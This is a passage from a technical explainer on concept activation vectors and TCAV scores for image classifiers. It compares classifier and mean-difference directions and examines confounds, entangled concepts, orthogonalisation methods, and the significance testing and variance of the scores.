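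The classifier direction in the formula is always less than 90 degrees from the mean difference, because $\Sigma$ is positive definite, so it never points entirely away from the concept. But the sign of the sensitivity also depends on how strongly the network responds to whatever else is in the direction, and the classifier is trained without information about that response.

### Scaling and regularisation

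A linear classifier's direction can point away from the concept even when no two activations share noise. Suppose a concept raises each of two independent activations by 1, and both have the same variance. The mean difference and the classifier then both give the direction (1, 1). Now multiply the first activation by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on it by 10, so that the network's output stays the same. The concept now moves the activations by (10, 1), and so does the mean difference. But the classifier's weight on the enlarged activation falls to a tenth of what it was, so its direction becomes (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.2, an angle of 79 degrees.

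Pahde and colleagues proved that logistic regression weights shrink in this way when there is no penalty on their size. In three image networks, they also found that classifier directions were further from the true direction on activations with high variance, while mean-difference directions were not. Rescaling the activations before fitting the classifier, which they note people often skip, brought its direction closer to the true one, though the mean difference was still closer.

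Regularisation means adding a penalty on large weights, which stops a classifier from fitting chance details of its training examples. TCAV usually needs it, because a layer has far more activations than the analyst has pictures. With a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, which penalises the squared weights, the direction becomes

$$v \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\lambda$ grows, $\lambda I$ dominates $\Sigma$ and the direction turns towards the mean difference. In the stripes example the direction is $(2 + \lambda,\ 1)$, so the badger sensitivity is $\lambda - 1$. The TCAV score is therefore 0 for any $\lambda$ below 1 and 1 for any $\lambda$ above it. The analyst could reverse her conclusion about the network by changing a setting of the classifier.

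She would normally choose $\lambda$ to make the classifier accurate on new pictures, and the most accurate setting usually keeps some of the noise cancellation. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, penalties chosen for accuracy raised the correlation with the true pattern from 0.44 to between 0.65 and 0.76, still far below what the conversion achieved. They warn in particular against penalties that set most weights to zero. The signal may be spread over many activations besides the few that remain, even though the short list looks easy to interpret.

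Multiplying the classifier direction by the covariance matrix can also give the wrong direction if the classifier was heavily regularised. If the penalty has already turned the classifier direction to (1, 0), the multiplication turns it past the right answer, to roughly (2, −1). Someone with labelled examples can avoid these problems by subtracting one class mean from the other.

### Timestamps, bright X-rays and artificial birds

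Nobody knows the true direction of a real concept, so Pahde and colleagues planted their own concepts in images. They used 25,331 photographs of skin lesions and added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures. They also used 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, sorted into five age groups, and brightened 20% of the pictures in one group. Networks trained on these pictures could learn the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut. A third dataset, adapted from FunnyBirds, consists of computer-generated birds in ten classes. A single part defines each class, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and every other part varies at random, so a network can recognise the class only by that part.

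To find the true direction, the researchers ran the same picture through the network with and without the artefact and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For the birds, they replaced only the defining part with a random alternative. They then measured each concept direction's alignment, which is its average cosine similarity to these differences, and its separability, which is how often it ranks a picture with the concept above a picture without it.

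Researchers compared mean-difference directions with those of a support vector machine at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image network. The mean difference had significantly better alignment at every layer in all three datasets, although the support vector machine separated the classes better. Other network architectures showed the same trend. As the researchers mislabelled more examples, the support vector machine's directions quickly got worse, while the mean-difference directions were robust to this.

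The alignment test somewhat favours the mean difference, because the average of the true differences is itself the difference between the means of two perfectly matched sets. The test still seems fair for this purpose, since a sensitivity score should measure how the output responds to the change in activations that the concept produces.

Pahde and colleagues next tested the effect on TCAV, starting with a linear model in two dimensions. Its gradient was (1, −1) and the concept direction was (1, 1), so its true sensitivity to the concept was zero. When they rotated the direction of the noise, the sensitivity along the mean difference stayed at zero, but the sensitivity along the classifier direction changed with the angle. Because a linear model has the same gradient for every input, even a small error in sensitivity moves the TCAV score from the neutral 0.5 to 0 or 1.

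For the birds, the correct result was a strong effect, because the networks had no other information to use. The researchers measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5 and averaged this over the ten classes, so the best possible result was 0.5. In VGG16 and another network, EfficientNet-B0, the mean difference reached 0.5 and the classifier directions scored lower. For some birds whose class depended on the wings, the classifier direction in VGG16 even gave a negative sensitivity to the wings. In a third network, ResNet18, every method reached 0.5, probably because its sensitivity to the concept was spread over the whole picture and noise in irrelevant regions mattered less. This measure may understate the errors, because a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1, so a direction with the wrong sign for every bird would still get the best possible result.

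Most of the bird classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new pictures, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would have accepted their directions. Choosing the most accurate classifier doesn't solve this problem, because in the stripes example the more accurate direction was the worse one. Schnoor and colleagues point out that accuracy is even less informative when the sets differ greatly in size. If 95% of the pictures are counterexamples, a classifier that rejects every picture is 95% accurate. Low accuracy doesn't prove that a direction is wrong either. The correct direction for stripes was only 64% accurate, because the noise was large compared with the effect of stripes.

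The choice of direction also matters when engineers use it to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained their networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the artefact's direction, then tested them on pictures that all contained the artefact. With timestamps as the artefact, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before the repair, 36% after a repair using the support vector machine's direction, and 69% after a repair using the mean difference. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. The mean difference had a smaller advantage in most other cases, and for real band-aids in the skin photographs all the methods performed about equally well. The timestamp result is still useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how the researchers defined the true direction.

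### A true confound stays in the mean difference

The mean difference also needs no tuning and is quick to compute, which is why *FastCAV* (2025) proposes a version of it as a replacement for the support vector machine. *FastCAV* subtracts the mean of all the pictures instead of the mean of the counterexamples, but the direction is the same. Martin had already suggested mean differences for TCAV in 2019.

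However, the mean difference removes only what is uncorrelated with the concept label. The bird experiment suited it because the other parts varied at random and averaged out. In the earlier stripes example, the outdoor setting is correlated with the label, so it keeps its weight of 0.5. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit for brain signals that occur together, and Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from mean-difference directions and tries to separate the correlated concepts they still mix.

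A classifier can sometimes point closer to the concept than the mean difference does. Suppose one activation measures stripes and another measures whether the scene is outdoors, which is true of 80% of the striped pictures and 30% of the counterexamples. The mean difference is (1, 0.5), about 27 degrees from pure stripes. If the stripes activation has a standard deviation of only 0.1 within each set, it separates the sets almost perfectly by itself, so the classifier formula gives the outdoor activation little weight and the direction is less than 2 degrees from pure stripes. But if the standard deviation is 1, the classifier relies heavily on the outdoor activation, and its direction is about 70 degrees off.

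This suggests that classifier directions are most vulnerable to confounds when the network represents the concept weakly and the confound strongly. That may well be true of the skin-lesion concepts that Nicolson and colleagues studied. Analysts rarely know in advance how strongly the network represents each, so switching methods doesn't remove the need for better examples.

### When to use the classifier direction

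The classifier direction is the right choice for predicting whether a concept is present. If someone wants to find every skin photograph with a ruler in it, cancelling noise reduces the errors. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals. The device has to read the patient's intention accurately, but its weights don't need to show where in the brain the intention arises. In one of their two-channel examples, the classifier's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct label, compared with 0.83 for the only channel that contained the signal.

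Pahde and colleagues likewise recommend classifier directions for concept bottleneck models, which first score an input on a list of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores. A sensitivity score requires the change in activations that comes with the concept, and the mean difference estimates that change better than a classifier direction does, provided that the examples are well matched. An analyst can compute both directions from the same pictures.

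## How concepts that occur together produce false sensitivity scores

The mean difference keeps any property that is more common in the concept examples than in the counterexamples, and that often includes other concepts. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties mostly appear on the same people, so a "beard" direction tends to contain some "necktie". Nicolson and colleagues call a direction entangled when it also responds to a second concept. Formally, they require every example of the second concept to have a larger dot product with the direction than any of that concept's counterexamples. Real activations rarely separate that cleanly, so entanglement is usually a matter of degree.

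### A small overlap can produce a full score

In the earlier grass example, a mixed direction gave stripes a score of 1.0 although the network ignored them. A much smaller overlap can also produce a false score of 1.0. Suppose the direction used for concept 1 is $v = s_1 + 0.5\, s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the vectors that concepts 1 and 2 add to the activations. Suppose also that the output for some class ignores concept 1 but responds to concept 2, so that for every input the gradient's dot product is 0 with $s_1$ and 2 with $s_2$. The sensitivity is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 for every input, so concept 1 gets a TCAV score of 1.0.

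If the analyst balances her examples much better and reduces the weight of concept 2 to 0.05, the sensitivity falls to 0.1. It is still positive for every input, so the score stays at 1.0.

With random counterexamples, the weight also varies from set to set. Suppose concept 2 appears in 35% of the concept examples and 30% of the pictures from which the analyst draws her counterexamples. If she draws 50 at a time, the weight is positive in about 78% of the sets, and the score averages about 0.78. Collecting more counterexamples makes the false score look more convincing. If she draws 500 at a time, the weight is positive in about 99% of the sets, and the average score rises to 0.99.

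The problem is worst near the end of a network. If the calculation from a layer to the output is linear, every direction scores either 0 or 1, which is why Nicolson and colleagues did not analyze the last convolutional layer of their networks.

### Overlap from the examples and overlap from training

Two concepts can overlap because they occur together in the analyst's examples, as happened with the striped photographs taken outdoors. She can fix this by balancing the two sets.

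Two concept directions can also overlap because the concepts occurred together in the network's training data. If red objects in the training pictures were usually triangles, learning to distinguish redness from triangularity would have improved the network's performance little, so it may represent them by vectors that point in similar directions. Balancing the examples used to find the concept directions doesn't remove this overlap, because it is in the network.

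Unbalanced examples can produce the same sensitivity and score as a real link between two concepts in the network. For example, suppose triangles raise the second activation in a layer, and the output for "triangle" is twice that activation. If red raises only the first activation, but the red examples contain too many triangles, the "red" direction might be (1, 0.5). The direction is also (1, 0.5) if the examples are balanced but red objects themselves raise the second activation by half as much as the first. In both cases, the sensitivity is 1 and the score is 1.0.

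But the score is false only in the first case, where painting an object red would leave the "triangle" output unchanged. In the second case, painting it red would raise the output, because red shifts the activations that the network uses to detect triangles. An analyst would then be right that the network responds to red, but might still misunderstand why, for example by concluding that it had learned redness as a separate sign of triangles.

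Nicolson and colleagues look for overlap between concepts by calculating the cosine similarity between the directions for every pair of concepts and arranging the results in a matrix. They find 30 directions for each concept, each with a different random set of counterexamples, and average the similarity over pairs of directions that used different sets, so that shared counterexamples don't raise it. The diagonal of the matrix compares directions for the same concept, which measures how repeatable they are.

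For a ResNet50 trained on everyday photographs, the directions most similar to "field" were "grass" and "earth". Those most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The link between "sidewalk" and "hedge" is less obvious, but many of the hedge examples showed hedges beside a path or a road. The matrix therefore indicated a problem with the examples, which the researchers could confirm by looking at them.

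A matrix like this covers only the concepts someone thought to include, and it can make a serious overlap look harmless. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are perpendicular and equally long, the direction $s_1 + 0.05\, s_2$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with $s_2$. Most readers of a heat map would take that for zero, but this direction still gave a score of 1.0 in the calculation above. In a layer with 100,000 activations, 0.05 is large, because two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.003 in magnitude.

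### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures in which they control which properties occur together, to see how entanglement affects scores. In the simple version, each picture contains four objects. Each object is red, green or blue, has one of four shapes, and is solid, spotted or striped. Every combination of two or three properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", is a class, which gives 69 classes, and a picture can belong to several. A network must tell the properties apart to classify the pictures accurately, so the researchers know roughly what an accurate network must be using.

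They trained the same small convolutional network on three versions of the data:

| Version | Link between red and triangle | Similarity of the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely | No positive association |
| One-way link | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can be any colour | Small and positive |
| Two-way link | Every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red | Close to the similarity of each concept with itself |

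They also measured the dot products of pictures with the concept directions. In the independent version, pictures of triangles had about the same dot products with the "red" direction as random pictures did. In both linked versions, the dot products were higher for triangles than for random pictures.

They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't include colour. In the independent version, only stripes and triangle had high scores across several layers. In the version with the one-way link, red had a high score too.

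Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for red is misleading because the network recognised the class in all 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures that contained striped triangles. If the network had relied on red, it should have missed some of the green and blue triangles.

This shows that the network doesn't need red, but not that red has no effect. A simplified network could start its "striped triangles" output at −7.5, add 5 for stripes, 5 for a triangle and 0.5 for red, and predict the class whenever the output is positive. A striped triangle would get 3 if it is red and 2.5 if it isn't, so the network would classify striped triangles of any colour correctly. But red would still raise the output, so a score of 1.0 for red would be correct. Comparing the outputs for striped triangles that differ only in colour would show whether red affects the output.

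I would still guess that much of the score is false, because the examples alone could have caused it.

In this version, the "red" examples are pictures of four red objects, all of them triangles because only triangles can be red. If all the permitted combinations are equally common, a third of the objects in the random counterexamples are triangles and a ninth are red. A mean-difference direction for red would then give "triangle" a weight of 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 and red a weight of 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89. Nicolson and colleagues used linear classifiers, which can give a confound less weight when the concept is easy to detect. This may be why the similarity they found was small, but a small similarity is enough to produce a high score.

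The experiment can't show how much of the overlap comes from the network and how much from the examples, because the researchers changed the training pictures and the examples together. To find out, they could take the network trained with the one-way link and find its "red" direction using red objects of every shape. Any triangularity left in that direction would come from the network.

If the counterexamples also contribute to the negative similarities between colours, as suggested earlier, those similarities should be weaker when there are more colours. For $k$ equally common colours with perpendicular vectors of equal length, the similarity between two colour directions is $-1/(k-1)$, so it should weaken from −0.5 with three colours to −0.2 with six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in a larger version of Elements with six colours.

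### When two concepts never occur apart

In the version with the two-way link, the sets of examples for "red" and "triangle" both consist of red triangles. The two directions therefore estimate the same thing and would be nearly identical in any network, so their similarity is not evidence of how this network represents colour and shape.

There may be no fact about which of the two concepts the network uses. A network that detects only red, one that detects only triangles and one that requires both would give the same answer for every picture in the dataset, so a high score for "red" would be equally good evidence for "triangle".

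The trained network is a fixed function, so we can still test it on a striped red circle and a striped blue triangle. If the "striped triangles" output stays high for the circle and drops for the triangle, then in an ordinary sense the network was using colour. Colour may well be the more likely answer, since Nicolson and colleagues could easily read colours from every layer of an Elements network, but found shapes and textures harder to read from an early layer.

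The network might also respond only when red and triangle occur together, or respond to red in large objects and to shape in small ones. Training did not constrain how it handles pictures with only one of the two concepts, so a second network trained on the same data might handle them differently. There isn't always a fact about which concept a network "really" uses, even though we can observe what it does with a red circle. In practice, an auditor needs to know whether the network will ever be given one concept without the other. A skin-cancer classifier whose training photos showed every melanoma beside a ruler will eventually be given a photo of a melanoma without one.

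### Position in the image

Position can be a confound, like colour or shape. A convolutional layer computes a set of numbers at each point of a coarse grid over the picture, and a concept direction has a separate weight for every number at every grid point. So if all the striped objects in the examples are on the left, the direction means something closer to "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues made such directions on purpose. In Elements, they placed the objects in one part of the picture. In everyday photographs, where they couldn't move the objects, they greyed out either the middle or the edges. To see where a direction has its weight, they calculated its spatial norm at each grid point, which is the length of the vector formed by the direction's weights at that point:

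$$S(h, w) = \sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{h,w,d}^{\,2}} .$$

Parts of the picture where the spatial norm is close to zero add almost nothing to the sensitivity. The norms were high roughly where the concept had appeared in the examples. When the concept could appear anywhere, each direction had an uneven pattern of norms that depended on its random counterexamples, and the norms became even only when the researchers averaged over many directions.

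They then trained a network on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". The directions "stripes" and "stripes on the left" both scored high for that class, while the score for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from the scores of random directions. An analyst who happened to collect striped objects on the right, and labelled the direction "stripes", could have concluded that stripes don't matter to the class. An unnoticed confound can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Used deliberately, however, position-specific directions show that the network's response to stripes depends on where the stripes are.

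The melanoma classifier was a less artificial case. The direction for "dark borders" had its highest spatial norms at the top of the image, although a dark border can run along any side. The researchers suspected that most of the examples had borders at the top, so they randomly flipped the images horizontally and vertically and recomputed the directions. The new directions were more accurate and their scores were significant in more layers, but the spatial norms changed only a little. Flipping had removed the imbalance from the examples, so the remaining unevenness probably comes from the network, which seems to represent a border at the top differently from one at the bottom.

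### Pushing directions apart

An obvious remedy for entangled directions that are too similar is to make them perpendicular, and Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They used networks trained to recognise blond hair and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The mean-difference directions formed two large groups, one for attributes associated with women and the other for attributes associated with men. "Beard" and "mustache" pointed in similar directions, while "mustache" and "makeup" pointed in opposite ones.

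Their method adjusts all the directions together so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j)^2 .$$

The first term is smallest when each direction matches its own mean difference. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, that is zero only when all the directions are perpendicular. The analyst can also penalize some pairs of directions more or less than others.

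After 300 rounds of adjustment, the directions were perpendicular or nearly so. To check that they still represented their concepts, the researchers measured how often each direction ranked a picture with the concept above a picture without it. On average this changed little, with the largest improvement for "pale skin" and the largest decline for "young". In one network, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 made the directions perpendicular and slightly improved the ranking. Much larger values ruined it, because when the penalty is large enough, training accepts any set of perpendicular directions, even ones unrelated to the labels.

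Ranking is a weak check because the test pictures contain the same correlations as the pictures used to find the directions. A "beard" direction that includes some "necktie" can rank pictures better than one that captures only beards. So when the ranking gets worse, the direction may have lost part of its concept or only a confound that helped it rank the pictures.

Steering gives more direct evidence. Erogullari and colleagues used a generative model that encodes a face as a list of numbers and can turn an altered list back into a picture. When they moved the encoding along the original "necktie" direction, the new picture showed a necktie and, in some cases, a moustache and glasses. The adjusted direction added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. This evidence comes from a handful of example pictures, with no count of how often each unwanted feature appeared.

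A more systematic test used planted artefacts. The researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The box therefore has a weight of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in the mean-difference direction for "timestamp". Blond hair also has a large weight, because timestamps were 80 times as common in blond pictures.

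They then suppressed the timestamp direction in the trained network. With the original direction, accuracy improved slightly on pictures that all had timestamps but fell significantly on clean ones, as one would expect if suppressing it had also removed information about blond hair. With the adjusted direction, the network did well on both. This is good evidence that the adjustment can help, and it doesn't rely on cosine similarities. But the researchers had labels for the timestamp, the box and blond hair, and the penalty can't separate a concept from an unlabelled confound.

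### Building the separation into the network

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change the network instead. They replace one of its normalisation layers, which normally rescale each activation separately, with a layer that transforms the activations $a$ into

$$Q^\top W (a - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. Multiplying by $W$, called whitening, makes the activations uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The matrix $Q$ then rotates them so that pictures of the first concept have high values on the first axis, pictures of the second concept on the second axis, and so on. A rotation leaves whitened activations uncorrelated, so the concepts end up on perpendicular axes. Training alternates between the network's ordinary task and the rotation.

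In four networks that classify scenes, the change altered accuracy by less than one percentage point after one extra pass through the training data. The researchers also divided the similarity of activations between pictures of different concepts by the similarity between pictures of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. It was still 0.85 in a network explicitly trained to classify the concepts, so teaching a network to recognise concepts does not by itself make them perpendicular. These figures compare the activations of whole pictures, not mean differences, so they don't measure how entangled TCAV directions would have been.

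Whitening also modifies the network, so an auditor who wants to know whether a hospital's existing classifier relies on rulers would learn about the modified classifier instead.

The new axes can still have confounds. With whitening at an early layer, the pictures that ranked highest on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis. At deeper layers, the "airplane" axis matched aeroplanes much better, but a picture of a sunset also moved up the axis. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may use the sky to detect aeroplanes. The "airplane" axis was perpendicular to the axes for the other concepts in the experiment, which did not include sky.

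### Perpendicular directions can still be wrong

One argument for perpendicular directions is that a linear classifier for red can give the same output whatever an object's shape is only if its weights are perpendicular to every change in activations that shape produces. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses this step in a proof that concept vectors must be perpendicular under certain conditions on how a model handles combinations of concepts. But a network trained only on red triangles may not meet those conditions, and making the directions perpendicular afterwards doesn't change the network.

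Even if the network does represent two concepts by perpendicular vectors, the adjustment may not recover them, because overlap is often lopsided. With the one-way link in Elements, a mean-difference direction for red gives "triangle" a weight of 0.67, but the direction for triangle gives "red" a weight of only 1/3 − 1/9 ≈ 0.22. In an extreme case, the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction for concept 1 is (1, 0.5) and the direction for concept 2 is already correct at (0, 1). They are 63 degrees apart. If the adjustment turns both by the same amount until they are perpendicular, they become about

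$$(0.97,\ 0.23) \quad \text{and} \quad (-0.23,\ 0.97) .$$

The direction for concept 1 has improved but still contains some of concept 2. If an output ignores concept 1 and responds to concept 2 with strength 2, its sensitivity to the concept 1 direction is 0.46, and concept 1 still gets a score of 1.0. The direction for concept 2 has become worse. If an output responds only to concept 1, its sensitivity to the concept 2 direction has gone from zero to negative, so concept 2 gets a score of 0 and seems to count against the class. The similarity matrix would show exactly zero for the pair.

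Some concepts are also similar for good reason. CelebA has separate labels for "goatee", "mustache" and "no beard". A goatee is a beard, so a correct "goatee" direction should point away from "no beard". Forcing the two to be perpendicular would produce a direction that doesn't represent a goatee. Something similar may have happened to "young", the concept whose ranking suffered most. The other labels include grey hair, baldness and a receding hairline, which are signs that a person isn't young.

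Language models have the same kind of overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that toxicity and sentiment may be inherently entangled, because toxic text usually has negative sentiment. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), researchers found directions for 1,036 concepts in Qwen3-8B. The direction for warmth had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the one for empathy, compared with a median of 0.163 with all the other concepts. Some of that similarity may come from stories in which warm characters are also empathetic, but some probably comes from the overlap in what the words mean. To test whether such close directions differ by more than noise, the researchers split each concept's stories into halves and computed a direction from each half. If the two warmth directions are much more similar to each other than to the empathy directions, the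 difference is more than noise, but it could still come from the stories rather than the concepts.

An analyst who wants to push directions apart therefore has to decide which similarities are mistakes. The penalty that Erogullari and colleagues use can be relaxed for pairs that belong together. Chen and colleagues note that full separation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky", and suggest grouping related concepts and separating only the groups. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept two directions, one for reading it from the activations and one for the change it makes to them. It penalizes overlap between one concept's reading direction and another concept's change direction. The change directions for "goatee" and "beard" can therefore stay similar, as long as the activations contain enough information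 to tell the two apart.

Rane and colleagues object that making directions perpendicular treats only a symptom of the underlying problem, which is analysing correlated concepts one at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends finding shortcut directions using examples from only one class, so that the real signs of the class are about equally common in both sets. This keeps some of the overlap out of the direction from the start, but it only works if the class contains pictures both with and without the shortcut.

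## What repeated runs, other layers and retrained models can show

Unlike these remedies, the standard safeguard for TCAV scores doesn't require the analyst to suspect a particular confound. She repeats the procedure many times with new counterexamples and accepts the result only if the scores consistently differ from chance. She can also repeat it at other layers, or on copies of the network trained from different random starting weights.

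### The significance test

Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even two random sets, so a direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the direction many times, typically 500, using the same concept examples and a new random set of counterexamples each time. Each run produces a TCAV score, and they use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. At one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but it did not pass the test. Among the directions that passed, stripes always ranked as the most important texture for zebras.

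Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of random directions instead of with 0.5. They fit 30 directions per concept, fit others to pairs of random sets, and test whether the two groups have the same mean score. The random directions' scores usually average close to 0.5, but the comparison doesn't depend on that. They also require a p-value below 0.01, because an analyst often runs many tests. Testing 20 concepts in 10 layers takes 200 tests, and a threshold of 0.05 would produce about ten significant results even if no concept had any effect.

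The test is good at detecting directions with no stable content. If the concept examples have nothing in common that the network represents, the direction from each run depends mainly on chance features of that run's counterexamples. The scores then fall on both sides of 0.5 and average close to it.

### Every run uses the same concept examples

A confound in the concept examples doesn't average out. Write $T$ for the score that a pure direction would get, $c$ for the average change that the confound causes, and $e_r$ for the chance effect of the counterexamples in run $r$. The score in that run is

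$$T_r = T + c + e_r .$$

Averaging over more runs shrinks the contribution of $e_r$ towards zero and leaves $T + c$. If the striped photographs mostly show outdoor scenes, they do so in all 500 runs, so averaging does not remove the effect of those scenes.

Even a tiny confound becomes significant with enough runs. Suppose a concept has no effect on the class, but a confound raises its mean score from 0.50 to 0.52. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, both for the concept and for random directions, then with $n$ runs in each group

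$$t = \frac{0.02}{0.1\sqrt{2/n}} .$$

With 20 runs per group, $t$ is about 0.6, which is far from significant. With 500 runs per group, $t$ is about 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.002. The extra runs don't change the network, the concept examples or the confound, so the analyst should report the difference of 0.02 along with the p-value.

The 500 runs also share one network, one set of concept examples and one set of class inputs, so they are not 500 independent pieces of evidence about the network. More runs would not remove an error that comes from what they share. She can use the p-value to judge what to expect if she draws more random pictures, but not what would happen with other photographs of stripes or another network.

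A set of random pictures could pass the test as a "concept". Suppose 30% of the pictures in the source are outdoors, but an analyst draws 50 at random and 18 of them (36%) are. She treats these 50 as concept examples and compares them with fresh random sets of 50. Suppose the class output responds only to the outdoor setting and the rest of the network is linear, so each run scores 0 or 1. About 78% of the fresh sets contain fewer than 18 outdoor scenes, so the average score is about 0.78. With twenty runs, testing that average against 0.5 gives a $t$ of about 3.

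To guard against this, the analyst could treat a dozen random sets as mock concepts, fit each one many times, and check whether the average score for stripes falls outside the range of the mock concepts' averages. Drawing new concept examples for each run would also help, because a chance surplus of outdoor scenes would vary between runs. But if striped things in her source are usually photographed outdoors, every new draw will have the same confound.

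### Why more counterexamples may not steady the score

Separate runs can give quite different scores. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* describes an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and analyses mathematically how much adding counterexamples reduces this variation. If the concept examples stay fixed while the number of random counterexamples, $N$, grows, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to $1/N$ under mild conditions, so doubling the counterexamples halves it. The variance of any one input's sensitivity falls at the same rate. In experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models, the direction's variance fell at roughly this rate.

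In many experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, even though the direction kept getting more precise. The paper attributes this to the problem described earlier, that a tiny change in the direction can reverse the sign of a sensitivity close to zero.

These reversals may not cancel, even across a large class, because all the inputs share one direction. Suppose 60% of the zebra photographs have a clearly positive sensitivity, and the other 40% all have the same gradient and zero sensitivity along the direction that the fits converge to. Any small error in the direction then makes the sensitivities of that 40% all positive or all negative. The score is 1.0 in half the runs and 0.6 in the others, a standard deviation of 0.2, however large $N$ becomes. If their sensitivity is small but not exactly zero, the score eventually settles, though this may take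 far more counterexamples than anyone uses.

For a stable score, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* therefore recommends dividing the random pictures used as counterexamples among several runs of modest size and averaging the results, because the variance of an average of $s$ independent scores falls as $1/s$. For a stable direction, which matters more for steering or repairing a network, it recommends using a mean difference and putting as many counterexamples as practical into one run.

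Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice on scores because splitting the pictures makes each direction noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. If a photograph's true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when the analyst uses all her pictures to find one direction, the estimated sensitivity will be positive in 98% of repetitions. If she splits the pictures among 20 runs, each run's standard error is about 4.5 times as large, and the estimate is positive in only 67% of the runs. The average score over the 20 runs varies less between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 instead of 0.15, but it varies around 0.67, which makes a fairly clear effect look weak.

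Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the pictures to find one direction and then calculates the graded, or smooth, score mentioned earlier. For $m$ inputs in the class, it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $S(x_i)$ is the sensitivity of input $x_i$ and $\tau_i$ is its standard error, which comes from the limited sample of pictures. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst chooses $\kappa$, which controls how sharply the score moves from 0 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation either way. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ runs, and its variance is no larger. A very large $\kappa$ gives the original TCAV score.

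The two recommendations are mostly compatible. Averaging is a reasonable way to make the ordinary score more stable, while α-TCAV is more efficient if the analyst is willing to change the score and estimate the standard errors.

But the "true sensitivity" in α-TCAV is the sensitivity to the direction she would get from unlimited pictures of the same kind, confounds included. An experiment by Schnoor and colleagues shows the difference this makes. They used 40 to 400 photographs to find directions for ten bird attributes, and compared the scores with those of two reference directions. One reference came from all the birds with and without an attribute. Some species have the attribute more often than others, so this direction may partly reflect species. The other averaged the differences within each species, which reduces that confound.

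As the samples grew, the variance fell for every type of score, but the error relative to the species-balanced reference rose modestly for some of the smooth scores. The directions were converging on a direction that still included species. Schnoor and colleagues state that smoothing cannot remove this kind of confound.

### A steadier classifier

The choice of classifier also affects how much the scores vary. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) compared mean-difference directions with those of a support vector machine, whose boundary depends mainly on the examples closest to it. A few unusual counterexamples can move that boundary a lot, but they barely change a mean. In ResNet50 networks trained to recognise melanoma, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.27 with the support vector machine and 0.11 with the mean difference. For a dataset of artificial shapes, however,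 the mean difference was slightly less stable in two of three networks.

Their most striking result comes from DenseNet121, an image classifier, trained to label hair in celebrity photographs as blond or not blond. They tested the concept "necktie" on the class "not blond". At one late layer, the support vector machine gave a score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.40, while the mean difference gave 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000.

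Aslam and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that the mean difference found the right direction. More than 99% of the blond people in the dataset wear no necktie, so the network could well have learned to treat a necktie as evidence against blond hair. But the people with neckties are mostly men. If the network treats a male face as evidence against blond hair, a "necktie" direction that contains "male" will score 1.000 even if neckties have no effect. Repeating the fit with other necktie-wearers from the same dataset would hardly change this, because most of them would be men too.

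### Different layers can disagree

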